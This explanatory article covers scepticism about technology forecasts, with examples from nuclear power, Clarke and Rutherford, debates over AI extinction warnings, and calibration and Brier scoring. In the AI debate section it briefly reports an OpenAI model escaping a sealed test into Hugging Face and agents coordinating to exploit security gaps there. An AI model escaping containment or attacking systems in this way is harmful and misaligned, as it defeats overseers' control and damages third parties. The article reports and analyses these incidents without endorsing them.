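# Scepticism about technology forecasts: when it is calibrated and when it hinders preparation

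## What technology forecasts claim and how they can be wrong

A technology forecast is a statement that a technology will reach a given capability, price or level of use, or have a given social effect, usually by a certain date. Governments, companies and investors rely on such forecasts when they decide what to build, what to regulate and what to ignore. Many confident forecasts have failed, and people often cite those failures as a reason to doubt a new one. Supporters of the new forecast tend to respond by citing experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. Both sides cite real cases, along with a surprising number of invented ones.

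### Four things a forecast can be about

A technology forecast may be about technical capability (whether anyone can make the technology work), price (what it will cost), adoption (how many people will use it) or social effect (what its use will change in the world). People often confuse these, but a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

Nuclear power attracted forecasts of all four kinds. The optimists were right about capability. Gielecki and Hewlett begin their 1994 article for the US Energy Information Administration, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who predicted in 1904 that control over radioactive decay would yield enormous energy from tiny amounts of matter. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and an experimental reactor produced electricity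 in December 1951. The first central power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached full power in 1957.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was then in charge of American nuclear development, told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the president of a Cleveland power company called the idea "a myth" at the time, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium had been free, customers would still have had to pay for the power station and the wires. By 1994, Gielecki and Hewlett wrote, running costs had risen so much that some existing plants might not be worth operating.

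In a 1972 forecast of adoption, the Atomic Energy Commission projected that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. In May 1994 the country had 99 gigawatts, about an eighth of the low end of the forecast, and no reactor ordered after 1973 had been completed. But nuclear plants supplied 21% of the country's electricity in 1993, so dismissing nuclear power as a fantasy would also have been wrong.

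In the same speech, Strauss also forecast social effects, namely an end to great famines, fast and nearly effortless travel, much longer lives and "an age of peace". He did not credit all of this to reactors. As with many forecasts of social effect, it is hard to say what would count as getting it right.

Timing applies to all four. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), transcribed at length in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke looked back at a novel he had written in 1947. He had put the first crewed satellites in 1970 and the first Moon landing in 1978, dates that most people then thought wildly optimistic. They happened in 1961 and 1969. Clarke was right that both were possible, but his dates were too late and, he admitted, his cost estimate was too low.

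### Heeded or dismissed, true or false

People can act on any forecast or dismiss it, and it may or may not come true, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The forecast comes true | The forecast proves false |
|---|---|---|
| **People heed it** | Preparation pays off. Soviet engineers took the intercontinental rocket seriously after 1945 and built one. | Effort goes to waste. American utilities ordered reactors for a nuclear boom that stopped short, and cancelled many of them. |
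| **People dismiss it** | The event finds them unprepared. American officials set the same rocket aside for almost five years. | Nothing is lost. Power companies ignored "too cheap to meter" and went on installing meters. |

According to Clarke, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody would build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead "for a very long period of time". The bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have to weigh about 200, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The Pentagon largely dropped long-range rockets until bombs became lighter. The Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket anyway and used it to launch the first satellite in 1957. Clarke counted himself among the "propagandists for space flight", so he is not a neutral source, and twelve years might count as a very long period, but the two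 countries did respond differently to the same forecast.

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* reports that American utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 nuclear reactors they had ordered since 1953. Gielecki and Hewlett attribute this in good part to slower growth in electricity demand after the mid-1970s.

The bottom right cell deserves more attention than it gets. Engineers and investors correctly dismiss bad ideas every day, but hardly anybody records these dismissals. People still remember the Strauss remark because of who made it.

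A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, whether or not anyone acted on the warning. A miss is an event that happens after people dismissed it or without anyone having warned of it. The base rate is how often claims of a given kind have come true. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new claim with. The choice of class matters because the base rate for "energy technologies" may differ from the base rate for "things physicists said were possible". Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them come true.

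### The famous failures, checked

Strauss did predict electricity "too cheap to meter", the phrase that heads most lists of failed promises. Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that he meant fusion, on which the AEC was then running a secret programme, but Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the forecast and said, "I hope to live to see it." In 1955, when he spoke publicly about fusion, he called it a very long-range prospect. So he meant fission. He also told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the trade journal *Electrical World* called the phrase a "delusion". The forecast is therefore weaker evidence that experts overpromise than it seems, because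 one official got carried away and much of the industry said he was wrong.

The paperless office is a better example because so many people believed in it. Quartz traces the idea to a 1975 *BusinessWeek* article, which predicted that paper had about ten years left. Computers spread to every desk as expected, but printers also got cheaper, and offices used more paper through much of the 1990s. Paper use did eventually fall substantially, decades later than predicted.

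A reader could make Clarke look either prescient or foolish by quoting selectively from a magazine article he wrote around 1970 about life in 2001. He thought that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably" exist by 2001. He expected a communications console in every home within ten years, and the end of the newspaper as people knew it. He also suggested that a few decades of breeding could produce an intelligent animal, perhaps from chimpanzee stock, to solve the servant shortage. The same article describes people calling up any newspaper in the world on a screen, searching a global electronic library and paying a flat monthly rate for calls.

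Lists of failed dismissals usually open with the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying long distances. The quotation site Today in Science History traces those words to his book *Side-lights on Astronomy*. It also quotes a passage that the lists leave out, from his article in *The Independent* of 22 October 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers flew. In that passage, Newcomb thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would discover natural forces able to carry them between continents faster than a bird. He expected flight, but mistakenly thought it needed new physics rather than a petrol engine.

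On 11 September 1933, nearly thirty years after his hopeful prediction, Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who looked to the atom for power were "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the passage as *The Times* printed it the next day. Rutherford was discussing what happens when an accelerator fires protons at atoms. A collision occasionally releases more energy than the proton brought in, but on average the process uses more energy than it produces, and he called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was right about that method. However, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable of about fifty words in the Otago Daily Times under the heading "A theory exploded", keeps the "moonshine" remark and omits that he was talking about firing protons at atoms.

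According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the physicist Leo Szilard read the *Times* report in London on 12 September and thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons that same day. Scientists achieved one nine years later. Backreaction reports that the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might make this possible and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared the weapon. Jenkin's interpretation is hard to prove, but if it is right, Rutherford's much-quoted dismissal was not an honest forecast.

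Some famous forecasts are fake. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. *Who said that?*, a USENIX conference slide, presents the quotation as fact. An IEEE Computer Society biography of Watson calls it "probably apocryphal", and Freakonomics reports that the editors of *The Yale Book of Quotations* could trace it no further back than a 1981 book of bad predictions. It probably grew out of a remark by Watson's son that IBM had taken the plans for a single model, the IBM 701, to some 20 potential customers, hoping for five orders, and received 18. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney of *USA Today* checked about half a dozen famous technology quotations and found one to be genuine.

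### Clarke's two failures

Clarke sorted the blunders he collected into two kinds, and his names for them are still used. A failure of nerve happens when somebody has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, where they lead. A failure of imagination happens when somebody reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

His best example of the first is a calculation that Professor A. W. Bickerton published in 1926 to show that no rocket could reach the Moon. To escape the Earth, an object must move at about 7 miles a second, and a gram moving that fast carries energy equal to 15,180 calories. A gram of nitroglycerine, which Bickerton took as the most violent explosive available, releases fewer than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the scheme was impossible because the explosive had less than a tenth of the energy needed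 to carry even its own weight away from the Earth.

The numbers are correct, but the argument wrongly assumes that the fuel has to escape the Earth. A rocket burns its fuel near the Earth and only the payload goes on, so a tenfold shortfall in energy means that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine, and a good deal more once the tanks and engine are included. Rocket pioneers had also already pointed out in print that kerosene with liquid oxygen holds much more energy by weight than nitroglycerine. A Soviet probe hit the Moon 33 years after the argument was made.

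Clarke's examples of the second kind include the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints the chapter. Comte could not have foreseen the spectroscope, which reveals the chemical composition of stars from their light, and Clarke did not blame him. He also included Rutherford, because nobody had discovered uranium fission by 1933.

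The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies. Anyone could have caught Bickerton's error by checking his steps, but checking would not have helped Comte, who needed to leave some probability for things he could not name.

But both categories cover only people who doubted too much. Clarke thought that too much imagination was "much rarer than too little", and his First Law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". These are claims about frequency, but he offered no count, which would have to include every impossibility claim that held up, such as those about perpetual motion machines. Clarke also said that he was concerned with "what, not with when". His cases are therefore a poor guide to dated forecasts, since someone who doubts that a technology will arrive within ten years can be right even if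 it arrives in thirty.

### Why the lists settle nothing

When Luke Muehlhauser studied long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he called most arguments he had seen on the subject "purely anecdotal". Writers defended long-range forecasting by listing a few forecasts that looked prescient, or dismissed it by listing a few that had failed.

Suppose forecasters make a thousand claims about technology. A sceptic could fill a book with a hundred that failed even if the other 900 came true, and an enthusiast could do the same with a hundred successes even if the rest failed. The books would look equally convincing, and a reader couldn't tell from either one what share of the forecasts came true.

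The history of nuclear power gives both enthusiasts and sceptics forecasts to cite. Enthusiasts can point to Rutherford in 1904 and to H. G. Wells, who predicted in 1913 that artificial radioactivity would be discovered in 1933. Wells got the year right, according to Bodanski (2004) in *Nuclear Power Development*. The sceptics' examples are Strauss and the AEC's gigawatt forecasts. These examples leave out everything else that people forecast about the atom in those years, which only a systematic study could supply.

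Even a complete collection of forecasts would be hard to score, for two reasons Muehlhauser describes. First, many forecasts are too vague. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is harder because, as Muehlhauser points out, it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Second, forecasters rarely state how confident they are. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Clarke's "probably" for ultra-intelligent machines could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain.

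Doubting a forecast means giving it a low probability, and that probability can also be too low, too high or about right. Suppose someone gives each of a hundred claims a 10% chance. If about ten come true, the doubt was well judged. If thirty do, it was excessive, and if only one does, it was too weak. A single claim coming true doesn't show whether the doubt was well judged, because a person who says 10% expects that to happen one time in ten.

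How much to doubt a forecast is also a separate question from whether to prepare for it. Bush treated them as one question in 1945, when he told the senators that the long-range missile was far off and added, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking." Whether to leave it out depended on the missile's likelihood and timing, but just as much on what it would do, how long an answer to it would take to build and what an early start would cost. A senator could have shared all of Bush's doubt and still voted for the research. Assessing a new forecast therefore means judging its probability, given the evidence for it and the record of similar forecasts, and then deciding what is worth doing now at that probability.

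## Three positions on whether to heed them

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote in a post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Within days the post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

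Both men forecast a social effect and gave a deadline, and Hubinger also gave a probability. People responded with arguments that were already years old. Some commentators would discount such forecasts. Others think people should heed a warning well before anyone can confirm it. A third group would start preparing without settling whether the forecast is right. These positions aren't specific to AI, and one of the arguments below is about a volcano, but the most heated recent disputes over them have been about AI.

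### Discount them

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. In a longer essay for Prospect the following month, he recalls that some early AI researchers expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades and regarded chess as a good test. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, but IBM had built it only to play chess, and it won by sheer calculation. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) cites Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's prediction, some fifteen years ago, that a man would walk on Mars within ten.

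A list of failures like this one can't provide a base rate, but Ball and Jones's main point is about who is making the forecasts. The people who now warn of extinction come from the industry that promised the metaverse, and Jones sees no reason to trust that industry more about its dangers than about its products.

The writer Andrew Doyle takes the AI warnings seriously because they come from researchers with formidable credentials, though he admits that earlier doom-mongering makes it tempting to dismiss them. Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable, and that knowing how to build these systems doesn't make someone an authority on everything they might do. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball writes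 that he could have made up that story himself without any inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", but he also suspects that today's AI is conscious, which very few cognitive scientists believe.

Such forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. But Ball writes in Prospect that when proponents are asked whether this includes empathy, they tend to say no and narrow the term to tasks that people can measure and grade. A forecaster can use such a flexible definition to claim success early or put off admitting failure. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly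 exaggerated* that people who say AGI is already here have confused high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Jones has a similar complaint about dates, saying that the industry has been calling unimaginable risks imminent for five years.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, has spent years pointing out the gap between demonstrations and products. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, published in December 2025, he forecast that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product", because a robot that performs in a laboratory still has to cope with people's houses. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport looked back at AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The head of Salesforce had promised a "digital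 labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, but Newport describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

That example soon became outdated. According to the newsletter Big Technology, by July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents were coordinating to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face. The general point still holds for forecasts of adoption and of most economic effects, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new tool. It is much weaker for forecasts of harm, because a criminal can do damage with a tool that no company would buy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will transform work quickly, observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption.

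For many of these writers, the most important argument is that alarm about the future draws attention away from present harms. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes, the theft of artists' work and AI-generated images of child abuse. He cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks that talk of extinction may give the industry a convenient smokescreen, intentionally or not. Alarm can also shift blame from a company to its model. Reports of the Hugging Face attack said a model had "gone rogue". According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, so the fault lay with the company's security.

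Someone can discount the forecast and still favour intervening in AI. Marcus called the existential threat "overblown" while urging caution about the speed of AI development, according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport wants somebody to intervene because he finds the AI companies' beliefs too strange for them to act reasonably. Jones says there is no evidence for Coxon's claim, but he also writes that AI could help to build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure and that these risks are serious. He is angry about the exaggeration partly because he thinks it makes people take those risks less seriously.

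### Heed them early

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, goes back to the boy who cried wolf. The boy in the fable was lying. People now say "crying wolf" about anyone who raises an honest alarm over something that turns out fine, and she thinks this makes people with real concerns afraid to speak. If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, she argues, it is worth putting up with as many as ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack. (This assumes that the villagers still come running the hundredth time.)

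So most warnings worth giving will be about things that don't happen. If Hubinger's estimate is right and the true chance is only a little over 10%, he has nearly a 90% chance of looking like an alarmist in 2036. Grace recognises that someone who only warns of unlikely events could raise any number of alarms and never be held accountable for them. Her solution is to collect many predictions from the same person or movement and score them, which is fairer than denouncing each danger that fails to appear.

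When people asked her whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf over some earlier GPT model, she answered that she couldn't recall anyone doing so. She later thought she had made the usual mistake, because she had accepted that a single unfulfilled warning would have been shameful. One reader of her essay called this attitude a reversal of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an enormous stake should govern how people live. In the reversed version, nobody should work to prevent a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure it will happen.

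In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticises people who dismiss warnings. He describes a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval, whether flying cars, cryptocurrency or dictatorship, and is right so often that he outscores all his colleagues. Alexander objects that a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes or is interesting" would do just as well. The futurist practises blanket scepticism: he gives every claim of a certain kind the same low probability, regardless of the evidence for it.

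In another of the essay's stories, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. Honest vulcanologists study the lava and occasionally raise an alarm. Members of a secret cult consult a rock inscribed "the volcano is not erupting" and report with great confidence that all is well. The queen and her successors punish the vulcanologists for false alarms and promote the cultists. After 500 years, when every adviser belongs to the cult, the volcano erupts and everyone dies.

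An adviser who never looks at the lava has a 96% chance of never being wrong over a forty-year career. The cult has about a 61% chance of getting through all 500 years without a mistake. A ruler who judges advisers by their results will therefore tend to promote people who ignore the evidence, and she will probably never find out that she is doing so.

She will also become too confident. Suppose she begins 99.9% sure that the volcano won't erupt, then hears the same reassurance from a roomful of experts and moves to 99.999%. The risk she allows for has fallen from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. But these experts are cultists who would have said the same thing whatever the lava looked like, so their agreement is no evidence about the lava, and she should have stayed at 99.9%.

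Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that Alexander had been too kind to the futurist. "Nothing ever changes" is itself a forecast, and it does badly when its accuracy is tracked. Several countries have recently fallen into dictatorship, cryptocurrency became a large business, and people once started making cars and aeroplanes. Mowshowitz would still keep the rock on a good forecaster's desk as a reminder not to get carried away. He adds that the rule's accuracy depends on what it is applied to. Rejecting every perpetual motion machine is always right, but rejecting every odd-sounding medical treatment will sometimes be wrong, since nothing in physics rules the treatments out. This is an argument for selective scepticism, or doubt that varies with the kind of claim, its source and the evidence for it.

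Selective scepticism takes time, though. In *leogao's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, leogao accepts that people need rules of thumb for rejecting most claims unexamined. He says he could completely refute the flat-earthers with enough work, and that it would be a huge waste of time. But he warns that somebody who always says "nothing ever happens" will be reasonable almost every time and miss the one thing that matters.

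People who would heed warnings early also worry about lead time, the time that preparation takes before it protects anyone. On Alexander's island the early signs are faint and the obvious ones come too late to act on, so a queen who waits for proof will be unprepared if the warning is true. American officials took the same risk with the long-range rocket after 1945. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* applies the point to AI policy, where governments are tempted to delay because of deep uncertainty, but delay carries its own risks.

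The difficulty with this argument is the number of alarms. Another of Grace's readers suggested that people hate false alarms because alarms go off constantly and drive them crazy. Grace's calculation works for wolves because villagers know roughly how often wolves come and how many sheep they take. It helps less when a stranger warns of an unfamiliar threat, because the villagers have no such figures for it.

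### Prepare without settling the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect people to stay in control of AI as it spreads, and they call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, measurements made now could not settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

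But Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask policymakers to accept this forecast. They expect experts to keep disagreeing, and they consider two obvious ways to handle it. One is compromise, which is unlikely to work because some measures that protect against one danger make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), but it would also concentrate power in those companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a danger in itself.

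The other is to multiply the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be, add up the results for each policy and choose the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a sound probability needs either a reference class, as an insurer has for car accidents, or a precise model, as a poker player has of the deck. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably quantify the consequences of each policy either, or even always be sure whether they would be good or bad.

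They would have governments look for robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They call the general approach resilience, meaning the capacity to take a shock and keep working, and they sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that any shock might test, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the ability to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI;
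- direct defences that help in any future, including early warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, for example through open release of models, so that defenders have it too.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe all but the last group as "no regret" policies. The last group is an exception because spreading AI widely helps if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously for now and be ready to change course. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their forecast but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, so one can accept the policies without accepting the forecast. In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

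The journalist Derek Thompson found this too relaxed. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 that such restrictions are expensive and don't last. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are public. They think restrictions could give governments a few months before similar models became widely available, and that governments would need to use that time to strengthen defences anyway. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their security holes, and to screen orders for synthetic biology. They admit that governments have done little of this. It takes legislation, money and cooperation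 among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with an order.

The newsletter Big Technology reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, with less theory. It called the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and said that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. It also said that discounting the fear completely would be unwise, given what the agents had done at Hugging Face.

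One objection is that nobody can prepare for everything. Deciding which dangers get money, and how much, takes at least a rough probability. Calling a risk "unwise to discount completely" already gives a rough probability, since it means the risk is high enough to matter. LawAI, which wants governments to keep their options open, says its argument assumes a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on open models also makes sense only if a dangerous superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon.

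They can reply that much of the work is worth doing anyway. Fixing a hospital's software makes it safer whether the attacker is a runaway AI, a criminal with a chatbot or a teenager. An official can justify paying for the repairs with evidence about attacks that are already happening, without counting the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so one camp's estimate isn't enough to justify a restriction.

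The first reply works well for cheap measures with everyday benefits, but not for an expensive measure that is useful only if the forecast comes true, or for one that helps in one future and does damage in another. Anyone deciding on those measures still needs to ask how likely each future is.

### Who gains from a warning

Jones uses the word "criti-hype" for an industry that advertises itself by warning about itself. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw credits the term to Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel set out the idea in an essay on criticism and technology hype, which Vice discusses in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

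Vinsel was writing about critics. Belshaw's example comes from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta has something like a mind-control ray for making people buy things. A critic who warns the public about the ray is repeating, in a disapproving tone, what the company would like investors to believe. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's later complaint that researchers who say they care about technology's harms keep studying the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies hurting people now.

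Jones applies the word to the companies. A firm that says its product might end civilisation is saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. He writes that when he hears of a new catastrophe, he no longer knows whether it is real or whether a company is about to sell shares. When the same firms ask for regulation, he suspects that they want rules costly enough to hold back their rivals. Hubinger's post encouraged such suspicions because it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took the post for either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing.

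It is easier to believe that the warnings were a gaffe than that they were marketing. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," Big Technology argues, because politicians seized on the warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the AI companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A dangerous product might impress customers, but few investors want the government to slow it down. According to a broadcast on Twin Cities PBS, Coxon denied that his post was a stunt and wrote that executives express milder fears in public than in private.

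This weakens the suspicion of marketing more than the suspicion of regulatory capture. A large company can profit from a licence or a testing rule if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. It is much harder to see how it would profit from a pause in its own work, so it matters what the people giving warnings ask for. Individuals can also gain when their employers lose. Big Technology mentions the podcasts, book deals and lobby group jobs open to people who speak out, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

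People who make other kinds of forecast have interests too. Zuckerman (2025) reports in *Govern or Be Governed* that Marcus called Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a "consummate salesman" for the idea that AI keeps improving as companies make it bigger. That kind of forecast helps to raise money in a way that a warning of extinction doesn't. Debunking can be profitable too. Alexander's fictional sceptic insults every strange idea in her column, and Mowshowitz says her real job is to get clicks.

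If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning carries no information, just as the cult's reassurance carried none. A listener should ignore it and judge the probability of the danger from the other evidence. Jones tends to go further and treat the company's motive as a sign that the claim is false, which doesn't follow. Ball doesn't need this argument about motive, since he thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and that many other people in the industry believe what they say. He disputes how much they know.

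### Where the three positions part

People who hold these positions agree on more than their tone suggests. Nearly all want some action on AI, and none thinks a forecast is true because it is stated confidently. They disagree on five points, and evidence could help settle most of them.

1. **The true record.** Ball and Jones say that most technology forecasts fail, and Mowshowitz says that "nothing ever changes" fails too. Both could be right, depending on which forecasts somebody counts.
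2. **What a failure implies.** Jones counts Gates's mistake about spam against Hubinger's estimate of extinction. Grace would hold a failed warning against the person or movement that gave it, and even then only as part of a longer record. Alexander suspects that people who bring up an old scare are mostly trying to remind their listeners of all the others.
3. **Who has been calibrated on AI.** Marcus marks his own predictions each year and is pleased with the results. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, who had earlier found futurists' predictions generally wrong, went on to check those of a prominent AI sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anybody has a sound basis for putting a probability on catastrophe.
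4. **Whether false alarms dull the response to later ones.** Jones thinks that the public has already stopped knowing what to believe. If he is right, the villagers won't put up with Grace's ninety-nine false alarms.
5. **The relative costs of error.** Grace's example makes a missed wolf a hundred times worse than a false alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that acting on a false alarm can be very expensive, especially if it leads a government to take control over what people may build, publish and research.

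## How to tell whether a forecaster or a sceptic is calibrated

Gary Marcus scores his own predictions each year, and Katja Grace would score the whole record of anyone who raises alarms. Both need a scoring method that applies equally to people who expect something to happen and people who doubt it. Meteorologists have had one since 1950. They had good reason to develop it because they make forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right.

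### One hundred forecasts

Suppose people make 100 claims about technology and 45 come true, which is roughly the share that a panel judged accurate in a famous 1967 list (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). An enthusiast gives every claim a 90% chance, and a blanket sceptic gives every claim 5%. A base-rate forecaster, who knows the overall record but can't tell a good claim from a bad one, gives every claim 45%.

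A calibration curve is a graph showing, for each probability a person stated, what share of those forecasts came true. The stated probability runs along the bottom and the share that came true runs up the side, so a well-calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. The enthusiast has a single point, at 90% across and 45% up, which is far below the diagonal because she expected too much. The sceptic's point, at 5% across and 45% up, is far above the diagonal because he expected too little. The base-rate forecaster's point is on the diagonal.

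A few forecasts provide little evidence of whether someone is calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent claims a 70% chance each, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer come true.

Meteorologists often add a horizontal line at the base rate. If someone's points all lie along it, events happen equally often whatever probability that person gives them, so the differences between the probabilities carry no information. *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (2017) also uses a line halfway between the horizontal and the diagonal. Forecasts with points on the diagonal's side of this line are better than quoting the base rate, and the rest are worse.

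### The Brier score

The Brier score puts the whole record into one number. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the gap, then average over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. (The version that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published in 1950 runs from 0 to 2, because it counts rain and no rain separately.)

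The enthusiast misses by 0.1 on the 45 claims that came true and by 0.9 on the 55 that didn't, so she scores (45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45. The blanket sceptic misses by 0.95 on the 45 and by 0.05 on the 55, and scores 0.41. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.2475. The enthusiast and the sceptic both do far worse than somebody who knew nothing and said 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

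The sceptic is slightly better calibrated than the enthusiast, because his 5% is 40 points from the 45% of claims that came true and her 90% is 45 points from it. If he had said 0% every time, they would have tied. He might still think he had won, because he would have been right about 55 claims and she about 45, and people who dismiss forecasts usually count correct calls.

A forecaster who knows how the scoring works may report something other than what he believes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that it was often easier to analyse the score than the weather, and wanted a score that nobody could improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". Statisticians now call this a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters can expect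 their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they can expect that score only by doing so.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. Someone who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being true can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.30 if she says 100% to sound decisive, and 0.25 if she retreats to 50%. In general, a person who believes p and says q adds (q − p)² to her expected score.

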